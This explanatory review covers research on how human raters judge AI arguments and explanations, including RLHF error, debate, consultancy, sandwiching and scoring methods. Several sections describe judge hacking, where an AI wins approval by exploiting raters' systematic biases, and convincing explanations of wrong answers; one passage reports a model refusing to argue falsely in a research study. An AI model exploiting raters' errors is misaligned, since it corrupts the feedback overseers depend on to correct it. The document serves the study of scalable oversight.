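# How People Judge AI Explanations and Arguments: Experiments on Human Supervisors

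## Why human judgement of AI arguments matters for training

AI developers rely on people to judge which outputs are good, both while training a system and when checking it afterwards. Researchers draw on machine learning and the psychology of judgement to study how well people do this when the system has knowledge they lack. In a typical experiment, researchers choose a question whose correct answer (the ground truth) they know, show a person an explanation or argument without telling them which answer is correct, and see whether the person's verdict matches the ground truth. This person is the judge, also called the "rater" or "supervisor".

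Suppose a model writes two hundred lines of code to merge two customer lists, and explains that where a customer appears twice, the program keeps the newer record. A rater who can't run the program and can follow only parts of it has to judge whether this explanation is right. The explanation is wrong because the program compares dates as text, which puts "9 March" after "10 March", so for some customers it keeps the older record. A second answer to the same request includes a correct warning that the merge fails on certain dates, but the rater prefers the first answer because the warning reads like an admission of unfinished work. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), describes the same problem, in which a model writes code for judges who can't tell just from reading it whether or how it will run.

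### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The rater's choice helps train the next version of the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Developers use the reward model in place of raters because paying people to read every answer generated during training would be too expensive.

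RLHF is still in use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists it among modern approaches, alongside direct preference optimisation, which trains on human choices without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI, which relies on written principles. The paper objects that these methods all shift the difficulty to specifying what people want, since preference data, reward models and written principles may each fail to capture what people intended. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) states that RLHF and direct preference optimisation work only if people judge outputs accurately.

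People make mistakes, of course, and some mistakes do little harm. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose A is the correct account of the code, B is the wrong one, and raters pick B 30% of the time through random slips (the percentages here are invented). The gap that best fits their choices, A's score minus B's, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The correct answer still scores higher, and more data only make the estimate more precise. If B's polished tone instead misleads people, so that 60% of them pick it, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, and the wrong answer scores higher. Adding a thousand raters with the same weakness would make this estimate more precise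 without correcting it.

Random errors in human judgements mean that training needs more data, while systematic errors change what the model learns. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the same distinction, noting that a model fitted to human answers can improve on its training data only by removing unsystematic errors. Training searches for outputs with high scores, so if raters overrate some feature, the model tends to learn to produce more of it. The result is judge hacking, in which an AI wins approval by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

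A rater who favours the longer answer only when she is tired still makes a systematic error, because her lapses all push the scores in one direction. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for the Cognitive Science Society, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list several possible sources of systematic error from older research on choice: an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, people's estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, and people often stop searching once an option seems good enough. They say the same distortions contaminate the feedback used to train production AI systems. But they concede that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, so it will take experiments to find out how large the distortions are there.

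### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot arm. They can judge other tasks that they cannot perform. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed. The customer-list program belongs to a harder group of tasks, where the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for the judge to find. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems correctly on such tasks. AISI describes this as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is dependable. For instance, an AI assistant might point the rater to the line that compares the dates, so that she only has to check that line. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns the automation of alignment research, argues that ordinary feedback is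 inadequate for hard-to-supervise tasks because human approval does not indicate correctness on them.

Irving and colleagues propose a training method called *debate*, in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game repeatedly, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. After training, developers could use just the opening answers. In the original design, the debaters choose what to defend and may even agree, but experimenters usually assign them opposing answers, one right and one wrong, to see which side wins.

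Training AI through debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. One of their examples, counting primes, shows why someone might believe this. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose a debater claims there are 170. The opponent demands a count for each half of the range, and because the two counts must add up to 170, at least one of them is false. The opponent points to the false half, the debater has to split that half in turn, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks the addition and tests that number, so she never has to count the primes herself.

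This can be proved when the judge is a fast algorithm. A judge that checks a proposed answer can settle questions in the complexity class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. A judge of a debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. But the algorithm always follows its rules, while a person reading an argument in English may misread a step or hold a false belief that one debater appeals to and the other cannot correct. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and say that whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question. One of their reasons to worry is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by prior beliefs instead of by its logic.

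Experiments that test whether debate helps usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has no opponent. The experimenters assign the adviser the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others, usually in equal numbers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with this kind of consultancy. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. This is close to the position of the code rater, who has the model's own account and nobody whose task is to attack it.

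### A question about people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argue that if people answered every question about what they want reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainties would be in the machine learning. People do not, partly because they are biased and partly because many questions require more knowledge or computation than any one person has. Advanced systems may therefore give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

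Debate could improve on direct questioning, because a judge may be able to follow an argument that she could never have thought of. But it could also make matters worse if the judge has strong confirmation bias. She might accept a misleading source and then refuse to hear why it misleads, so the best strategy would be to supply misleading sources. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate corrects a judge's weaknesses if her ability is above some threshold and magnifies them if it is below. There might be a wide zone between the two, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Irving and Askell say that only experiments can show which side of the threshold people are on.

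In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with two human debaters, a human judge, and no machine learning. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is an honest one. Debaters picked at random might not reveal the winning strategy, because they may lose when they lie merely for lack of practice, whereas an AI system would get a great deal of practice.

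They suggested two kinds of task. In one, two debaters argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal a single pixel. In the other, two experts debate a question that their field has settled, and a layperson judges. In both tasks, debaters who know more than the judge stand in for debaters who reason better than she does, and the judge can check a few facts herself. Without such facts a debate is pointless, as it would be if two people who had seen a coin land argued about the result in front of someone who had not.

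Irving and Askell stress a weakness in their proposal to use human debaters in place of AI systems. Human debaters may give themselves away by hesitation or tone of voice, and experts may have spent their careers learning to explain the truth, with no practice at building a consistent falsehood. Either problem makes honesty look stronger than it is. Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make an unsound method look sound, so they thought a negative result might deserve more trust than a positive one. To the objection that future training methods will differ from today's, they replied that people will stay the same even though the algorithms may change. This is a fair reply about the judges, but it is weaker for the debaters, because a human liar is a poor substitute for a highly trained system.

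Language models can now argue a case in prose, and the question about judges is still open. In August 2025, AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) set out the programme of the Alignment Project, a research fund. According to AISI, the fund stood at £27 million by February 2026, and its first 60 projects included work in cognitive science. The agenda states the problem more generally than the 2019 paper did. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. Raters judge these outputs for training, but they and any AI assistants helping them know less than the model. The problem is how developers should design the procedure so that the outputs end up good despite the raters' flaws.

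AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules under which imperfect participants still produce a good outcome. Experimenters could directly test many of its sub-questions, such as whether people judge better when they can question the model, whether more time helps enough to justify collecting fewer verdicts, and whether raters with an AI assistant ignore it or follow it uncritically. AISI also keeps all-human experiments in its agenda for oversight procedures that language models cannot yet carry out.

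While the 2019 paper concentrated on the judge of a debate, *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, covers human judgement throughout training and use. People curate the data, state the preferences, audit the finished system and monitor it while it works. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the cognitive and social properties of all these judgements "remain strikingly under-examined", and they name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context; their values differ and conflict; they can attend to only so much and review only so many outputs; they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise; and they cannot reliably check work beyond their own expertise.

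The last problem on the list is the first one the code rater meets, and her preference for a finished tone is an example of the bias listed first. Contested values are a different kind of problem. AISI's formulation and experiments with an answer key both assume that each output has a true quality, so neither is much help with questions on which well-informed people would keep disagreeing.

### Terms for the judge's errors

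Some of the vocabulary comes from older research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to give too little weight to contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *Confirmation bias*, which is not specific to machines, is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, someone convinced that a make of car is reliable reads the good reviews closely and blames the bad ones on careless owners.

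Two other terms describe errors in particular cases, whatever their cause. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, as when a traveller trusts a translation app's mistaken "contains no nuts". *Underreliance* means rejecting an output that is right, as when a bank customer dismisses an accurate fraud warning as a nuisance. Confirmation bias can lead to both errors, because it inclines a judge to accept wrong answers that fit her existing beliefs and reject right answers that conflict with them.

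Shi and colleagues note that overreliance and underreliance both lower the performance of a person and an AI system working together. In training, accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for it, and rejecting a right answer penalises the model. Telling judges to be more suspicious may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so researchers who count only the wrong answers people accept can mistake general distrust for better judgement.

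## How the experiments are designed and scored

Researchers need questions they can mark but the judge can't, so they use only questions that someone can already answer or look up. Because nobody can measure how often judges are right about answers that no one can check, researchers create a smaller gap in knowledge between a judge and a better-informed AI. How far the results extend to larger gaps is debatable.

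### Creating the gap

Some experiments hide a text from the judge to create an *information asymmetry*. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about science-fiction stories they had not read. AI advisers with access to the full story argued for an answer, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The experimenters used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, so they could trust their answer key.

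Hiding the text puts every judge at the same disadvantage, regardless of ability. But a judge could close this gap by reading the story, whereas the code rater can read all two hundred lines and still not know what they do. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their advisers differ from their judges only in access to information. They add that their results apply only where advisers can supply verified evidence, since otherwise an adviser with the wrong answer could invent an account to fit it.

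Researchers can also ask questions from a field the judge has not studied. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The judge sees the whole question and lacks only the training to answer it, which is closer to the code rater's position. But the knowledge gap varies between people, and a judge can narrow it with a search engine. For a study that allowed online research, the experimenters reworded questions from existing materials so that participants couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact text.

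In the long run, researchers worry most about gaps in ability, where the AI reasons better than the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) created such gaps in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, logic and science questions. Compared with answering unaided, debate helped the LLM judges when the experimenters hid a text from them, but results were mixed on tasks where the judges saw everything. Findings from hidden-text experiments may therefore not hold for gaps in ability. Using LLM judges lets researchers set the size of the gap by choosing the models, but it provides no direct evidence about people, who may make different mistakes.

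### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts work with the model to get the task done reliably, without help from the experts, who then score the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first such experiment, a simple version of the design, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

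Suppose that people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model was trained on a great deal of medical research, along with outdated studies and misinformed posts. The group may question the model, compare its answers to repeated questions, or train it further, but may not ask a clinician or read the medical literature. When the group believes it has succeeded, clinicians compare the model's behaviour with that of a model trained under clinicians' supervision. If the group's model falls short, the researchers revise their method and start again. Bowman and colleagues want a method that works on the first attempt, because people who use it on systems more capable than experts will have no experts to tell them that they failed.

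Their own experiment simplified this design. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Kenton and colleagues also use an answer key. A key makes scoring easy, but it limits researchers to questions with settled answers and doesn't show how well the model would have done under expert supervision.

Sandwiching also requires non-experts who perform worse than the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants from the results because those two outperformed the model without its help. Working alone, they scored 84% on exam questions and 89% on a reading task, while the others scored 57% and 49%. Excluding them keeps the model between the non-experts and the experts, but the results then describe only people selected for doing worse than the model.

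*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) recommends giving hand-picked experts the same training as ordinary raters, and using sandwiching only if the two groups' ratings still differ. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software development, where the user cannot fully specify what she wants or reliably check what the model builds. It measures success by how close her supervision comes to an expert's.

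### How often the AI is wrong

Researchers also decide how often the AI defends a wrong answer. In most consultancy experiments, it does so half the time. A judge who always agrees then scores 50%, and the experimenters get equally precise estimates of how judges handle right and wrong advice. But few people would use an AI system that was wrong half the time, so the design doesn't test the temptation to defer to one that is usually right.

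Recchia and colleagues kept their model's own answers, which were right 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is closer to the situation of a working rater, who often has good reason to defer to the model. But most of the resulting data concern right answers. In the first of their two studies, each participant judged four questions, and the model was wrong on only one.

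A model's own mistakes may also differ from the ones experimenters assign. A model argues for its own wrong answer much as it would for a right one, but it may argue badly when told to defend an answer it would not have chosen, because developers train models to be truthful. Khan and colleagues found that their advisers often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Picking the most tempting wrong answer reduced the problem, since the story then left some room for argument.

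### Baselines

A judge's score means little without something to compare it with. One baseline is the score of judges who see only the question and the possible answers. Human judges scored 60% this way on Khan and colleagues' hidden stories, where guessing would get 50%. For an upper limit, the experimenters cite an earlier result of 89% for people who could read the text. That leaves about 29 points of room for a procedure to improve judges' scores on these questions.

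Another baseline is the model's score alone, which is also what a judge would score by accepting everything the model says. A judge who does better with the AI than without it may only be deferring to a system that knows more than she does, so the pair must beat the model alone to show that she contributes something. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, use the term *synergy* when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. When experimenters make the AI wrong half the time, the model alone scores 50% and is easy to beat.

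When Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, they ran consultancy both with advisers arguing for the right answer and with advisers arguing for the wrong one, then averaged the judge's accuracy across the two cases. They also limited transcripts of both procedures to 900 words, so that debate could not make judges more accurate merely by giving them more text.

In open consultancy, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how often the adviser chooses the right answer. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger, in which developers also train the adviser to convince judges. Roger argues that open consultancy is a strong baseline only with this training. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained the adviser this way, but both still found open consultancy hard to beat reliably.

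Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to comparing procedures by the judge's accuracy. Because current models are mostly truthful, a procedure in which the judge always believes the AI's chosen answer would score very well, even though it involves no oversight. One model they tried on school mathematics chose the right answer over 90% of the time. Making the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time removes this problem, but they consider the resulting baseline too weak, as Kenton and colleagues did earlier. If debate beats it, that shows only that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time.

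They propose measuring how much the AI gains by arguing for the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and $p_F$ the probability that she gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The *agent score difference* is

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_T - \ln p_F$$

If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. If she believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate her verdicts are.

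This measure and the judge's accuracy can disagree partly because of the logarithms. Suppose the AI instead earns one point whenever the judge accepts its answer, and that she accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. Her accuracy in half-wrong consultancy is then

$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

so it rises and falls exactly with $a - b$, the AI's advantage from being right. Under this simple reward, accuracy in half-wrong consultancy already measures the incentive to be truthful. The objection to consultancy as a weak opponent still stands, and so does the objection to open consultancy, where accuracy depends on how truthful current models happen to be.

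Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems with one small LLM judge, using Brier scores (explained below) in place of logarithms. Debate scored about 1.4, a single argument that the judge could not question about 1.2, and consultancy about 0.3. They suggest the exchange with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. They call the experiment a small demonstration, and it did not test whether people have the same weakness.

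They also acknowledge that such experiments work only if models can play a convincing liar on request. A team at New York University had trouble getting models to do this. To create a gap in skill, the team recruited judges with no programming experience and showed them a short program, an input and two possible outputs. The judges had to say which output the program would produce, with the help of a search engine and either a debate between two models or a single consultant. Consultancy was partly a check on the design. If non-programmers could easily see through a consultant defending the wrong output, the AI had no advantage to exploit, and the experiment would not resemble supervising a far more capable system.

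The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used fairly easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus. Opus refused to help when the prompt hinted at lying. The team removed the hints and gave it a step-by-step record of the program's run, altered to support the wrong output, but it still made obvious mistakes. On easy questions the models could not argue competently for wrong answers, and on harder ones the models on both sides made too many errors. Judges did so well in consultancy that the team considered the setting invalid and dropped the study. They did not count this against debate, because a test of debate requires persuasive, dishonest advisers, which they never had. They thought a laboratory with models not trained to refuse might succeed.

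### Scoring the verdicts

Overall accuracy mixes two abilities that researchers should report separately. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and $F$ the share of right answers that she rejects. Overreliance is then $1-H$ and underreliance is $F$. If the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, her accuracy is

$$eH + (1-e)(1-F)$$

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers and 75 are right. Judge A accepts all of them. Judge B rejects 10 of the 25 wrong answers and 9 of the 75 right ones. The last row of the table shows how the judges would score if the AI were wrong half the time and each judge still rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates.

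| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected ($H$) | 0% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected ($F$) | 0% | 12% |
| Accuracy when 25% of answers are wrong | 75% | 76% |
| Accuracy when 50% of answers are wrong | 50% | 64% |

Judge B can find some errors and Judge A can find none, yet their scores differ by only one point at the AI's natural error rate. If the AI is wrong in fewer than about 23% of cases, Judge B scores lower than Judge A because she rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

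Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a judge's ability from her readiness to reject. It assumes that each answer strikes her as more or less suspicious. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she rejects any answer above some threshold. Her *sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

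$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. The *response criterion* gives the position of her threshold:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A positive $c$ means the judge is reluctant to reject, and a negative $c$ means she rejects readily. For Judge B, $z(0.40)$ is about −0.25 and $z(0.12)$ is about −1.17, so $d'$ is about 0.92 and $c$ is about 0.71. She is moderately good at telling correct from incorrect and clearly reluctant to reject.

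Judge A's sensitivity cannot be computed because $z(0)$ is infinite. A common correction adds half a rejection to each count and one to each total. Because there are fewer wrong answers than right ones, this would give her a $d'$ of about 0.41 even though she treated all the answers alike. For judges this extreme, the raw counts are a better guide than the corrected $d'$.

Judge B's reluctance to reject is sensible when the AI is usually right. With a neutral criterion and the same sensitivity, she would be right about 68% of the time at either error rate. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she would do better by accepting everything it says, and even the best possible criterion would bring her only to about 77%. So with the same judges, a study could find almost no gain over the AI alone when the AI is wrong 25% of the time, but a large gain when it is wrong half the time. Comparing two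 such studies requires $H$ and $F$, or $d'$ and $c$, as well as overall accuracy.

Even sensitivity and criterion may change with the experiment's design. A judge who learns that the AI is wrong half the time has reason to reject more often, which shifts her criterion. Natural mistakes may also be harder to detect than ones assigned by the experimenters, which would lower her sensitivity.

When judges report probabilities, researchers often use the *Brier score*. If a judge gives the correct answer a probability $p$, her score on that question is $(1-p)^2$, and lower is better. She gets 0.01 if she gave the correct answer 90%, 0.81 if she gave it 10%, and 0.25 if she gave it 50%. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score.)

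The Brier score also depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and always gives the AI's answer a 75% chance of being correct. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she averages about 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 of a judge who always says 50%. If the AI is right only half the time, she averages about 0.31, which is worse. Recchia and colleagues similarly explain why one of their groups had a better Brier score than another by saying that it had mostly deferred to a model that was usually right.

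None of these scores shows whether the AI changed the judge's mind. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may have believed it already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, and found that 10 used a pair of measures that take the person's first answer into account. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when theirs was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Other studies counted only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answer, which doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

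### Order, prior beliefs and sample size

If the right answer always comes first, a judge who favours the first option will look more able than she is. A judge who can't tell the answers apart but picks the first one 60% of the time would score 60%, but only 50% if the right answer came first in half the cases. Experimenters prevent this error by *counterbalancing*, which means putting the right answer in each position equally often. Some answers are also easier to defend than others, so experimenters may have each AI adviser argue for both answers to the same question. Khan and colleagues did this when they compared advisers with one another. With human judges, they randomised both the position of the answers and which answer each adviser defended.

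To measure a change of mind, researchers have to ask for the judge's opinion before she sees the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did so. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues asked participants for probabilities before they saw the AI's answer, after they read it, and after they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. This let the researchers separate the effect of reading the answer from that of checking it. But asking for an opinion first may affect the later answers, since a person who has committed herself may be slower to change her mind. Raters who produce training data don't usually write down their own answer first.

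Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing many effects and reporting those that look impressive. A study that tests eight independent effects at the usual 5% significance level has about a 34% chance of finding at least one even if none is real. *Preregistration* guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data, so readers can tell planned tests from later exploration. Recchia and colleagues preregistered eight hypotheses for their first study and three for their second. The first study's most encouraging result, which concerned cases where the model was wrong, came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be tested on new data.

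A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power to distinguish Judge A from Judge B by overall accuracy, a study would need about 29,000 verdicts from each when 25% of the AI's answers are wrong, but only about 190 from each when half are wrong. These figures assume that all verdicts are independent, which they are not if one person gives many of them. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people for their second study and gave each 48 questions, aiming for 90% power to detect four more correct answers per person. If a study of that size finds no difference, there may still be a smaller one.

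### Who acts as the judge

In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers. The studies averaged about 309 participants, and seven used a simulated AI system. In about half of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a poor match for real decisions. An online participant who answers four questions about contract law lacks the assigned role, relevant training and surrounding organisation that Gaube and colleagues describe for overseers in hospitals and other high-risk settings, such as a senior radiologist who audits an AI system's readings of scans.

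The raters who supply training data fall between the two. They do the work for pay, often through a labelling company, and may have to judge subjects they never studied. Bowman and colleagues hired their participants through such a company. Recchia and colleagues used the research platform Prolific for their first study. Participants spent a median of seven minutes on a question, and the researchers worried that some had not tried hard. For the second study, they hired freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task, and paid them $17.50 a question. Even then, at least one participant delegated the work, which the rules allowed.

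Careful selection yields judges who are more attentive but less typical. Khan and colleagues began with 30 people from an annotation platform and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and the quality of their explanations. They deliberately ignored how often each person matched the answer key, because in real supervision there would be no key to select by. The reported accuracy is for the 21 only, and unscreened raters would probably do worse.

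## How explanations change what people accept

An explanation can make a flaw visible. If the model in the customer-list example writes that its program compares dates as text, the rater can try two dates on paper and find the mistake. An explanation can also make an answer more convincing without giving her anything to check. "The program compares the dates carefully and keeps the newer record" sounds competent whether or not the program works.

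To find out whether an explanation exposes flaws or only convinces, researchers compare judges who see the AI's answer and an explanation with judges who see the answer alone, and count acceptances separately for right and wrong answers. Judges accept fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones if the explanation exposes flaws, but more of both if it only convinces. In signal detection theory, the first effect is an increase in the judges' sensitivity, and the second is a shift in their response criterion towards acceptance, with sensitivity staying about the same.

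Overall accuracy can hide the difference because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a judge's acceptance of both right and wrong answers rises by 10 percentage points. Accuracy then rises by six points, even though the judge has become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A judge may also find an explanation clear and still make worse decisions with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people), its usefulness for their purposes, and its faithfulness to how the model reached the answer. The experiments below mostly measure usefulness, by scoring people's decisions.

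### Explanations and team accuracy

By 2020 many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together, so people could have improved just by deferring to the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0% by itself.

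Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlights on the most influential words in a review or a written justification for a logic answer. On every task, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

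Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining more than one answer. In a pilot study with 150 crowd workers, one group saw highlights for both the positive and the negative reading of each beer review. Wrong recommendations misled this group less than people who saw highlights only for the AI's choice, but the group performed worse overall. The researchers then tested a system that explained the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low. This did not significantly improve accuracy either.

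### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right, though perhaps not consciously. They disagree with another response to such results, that people are prone to overreliance and explanations cannot change this.

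A simplified version of their argument shows how this works (the amounts are invented). A participant earns 10 cents for each right answer, and she thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If she always accepts its answer, she loses an average of 2 cents per question. Checking is worthwhile only if the effort costs her less than that. In general, if the reward is $B$, her estimate of the AI's error rate is $e$, and a reliable check costs her $k$, she should check when

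$$eB > k$$

An explanation that cuts the cost of checking from 3 cents to 1 cent will change her decision, but one that takes as much work to check as the original question will not. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments often used the second kind. For example, a person guessing the calories in a photographed meal saves little effort if the AI lists the calories in each ingredient, because she then has to judge every item.

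In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to follow or the maze was hard.

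A maze suits this argument because finding the way out takes a long search, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Effort is only part of the code rater's problem. If she doesn't know how the programming language compares text, doubling her pay may make her read longer but no more likely to find the mistake.

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the 2020 study of team accuracy, wrote *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) to explain why results in the field were so inconsistent. They argue that an explanation helps a person make decisions only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer, so describing the AI's reasoning is not enough by itself. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. For instance, a bank clerk can confirm that a loan applicant has missed two payments, but no explanation will let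 her confirm that the applicant will default next year.

Fok and Weld's account concerns whether an explanation lets people check the AI's answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' concerns whether people will make the effort to check. Together, the two accounts imply that explanations should improve judgement only where they make checking both possible and easy.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging a person's reliance on AI by its outcome and judging it by her strategy. Accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake if judged by outcome, but it may be a reasonable strategy if the AI is usually right and she can't check. The distinction matters when assigning blame, but training rewards the AI for a wrong answer she accepts whether or not her strategy was reasonable.

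### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested written explanations while varying how much people could check the AI's work. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, and was in one of five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages. The fourth saw the passages, verdict and explanation. The fifth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

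ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often each group gave the same answer as ChatGPT, calculated from the accuracies that Si and colleagues report. Only the groups in the third and fourth rows saw the verdicts, so for the other groups "agreement" means only that their answers matched ChatGPT's.

| What participants saw | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference |
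|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation judged 74% of the claims correctly, against 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claim. They took about one minute per claim, while readers of the passages took two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If ChatGPT had been wrong on half the claims and people had agreed with it at the same rates, the explanation group would have scored 61% and the passages group about 66%. The two groups would tie if ChatGPT were wrong about 30% of the time.

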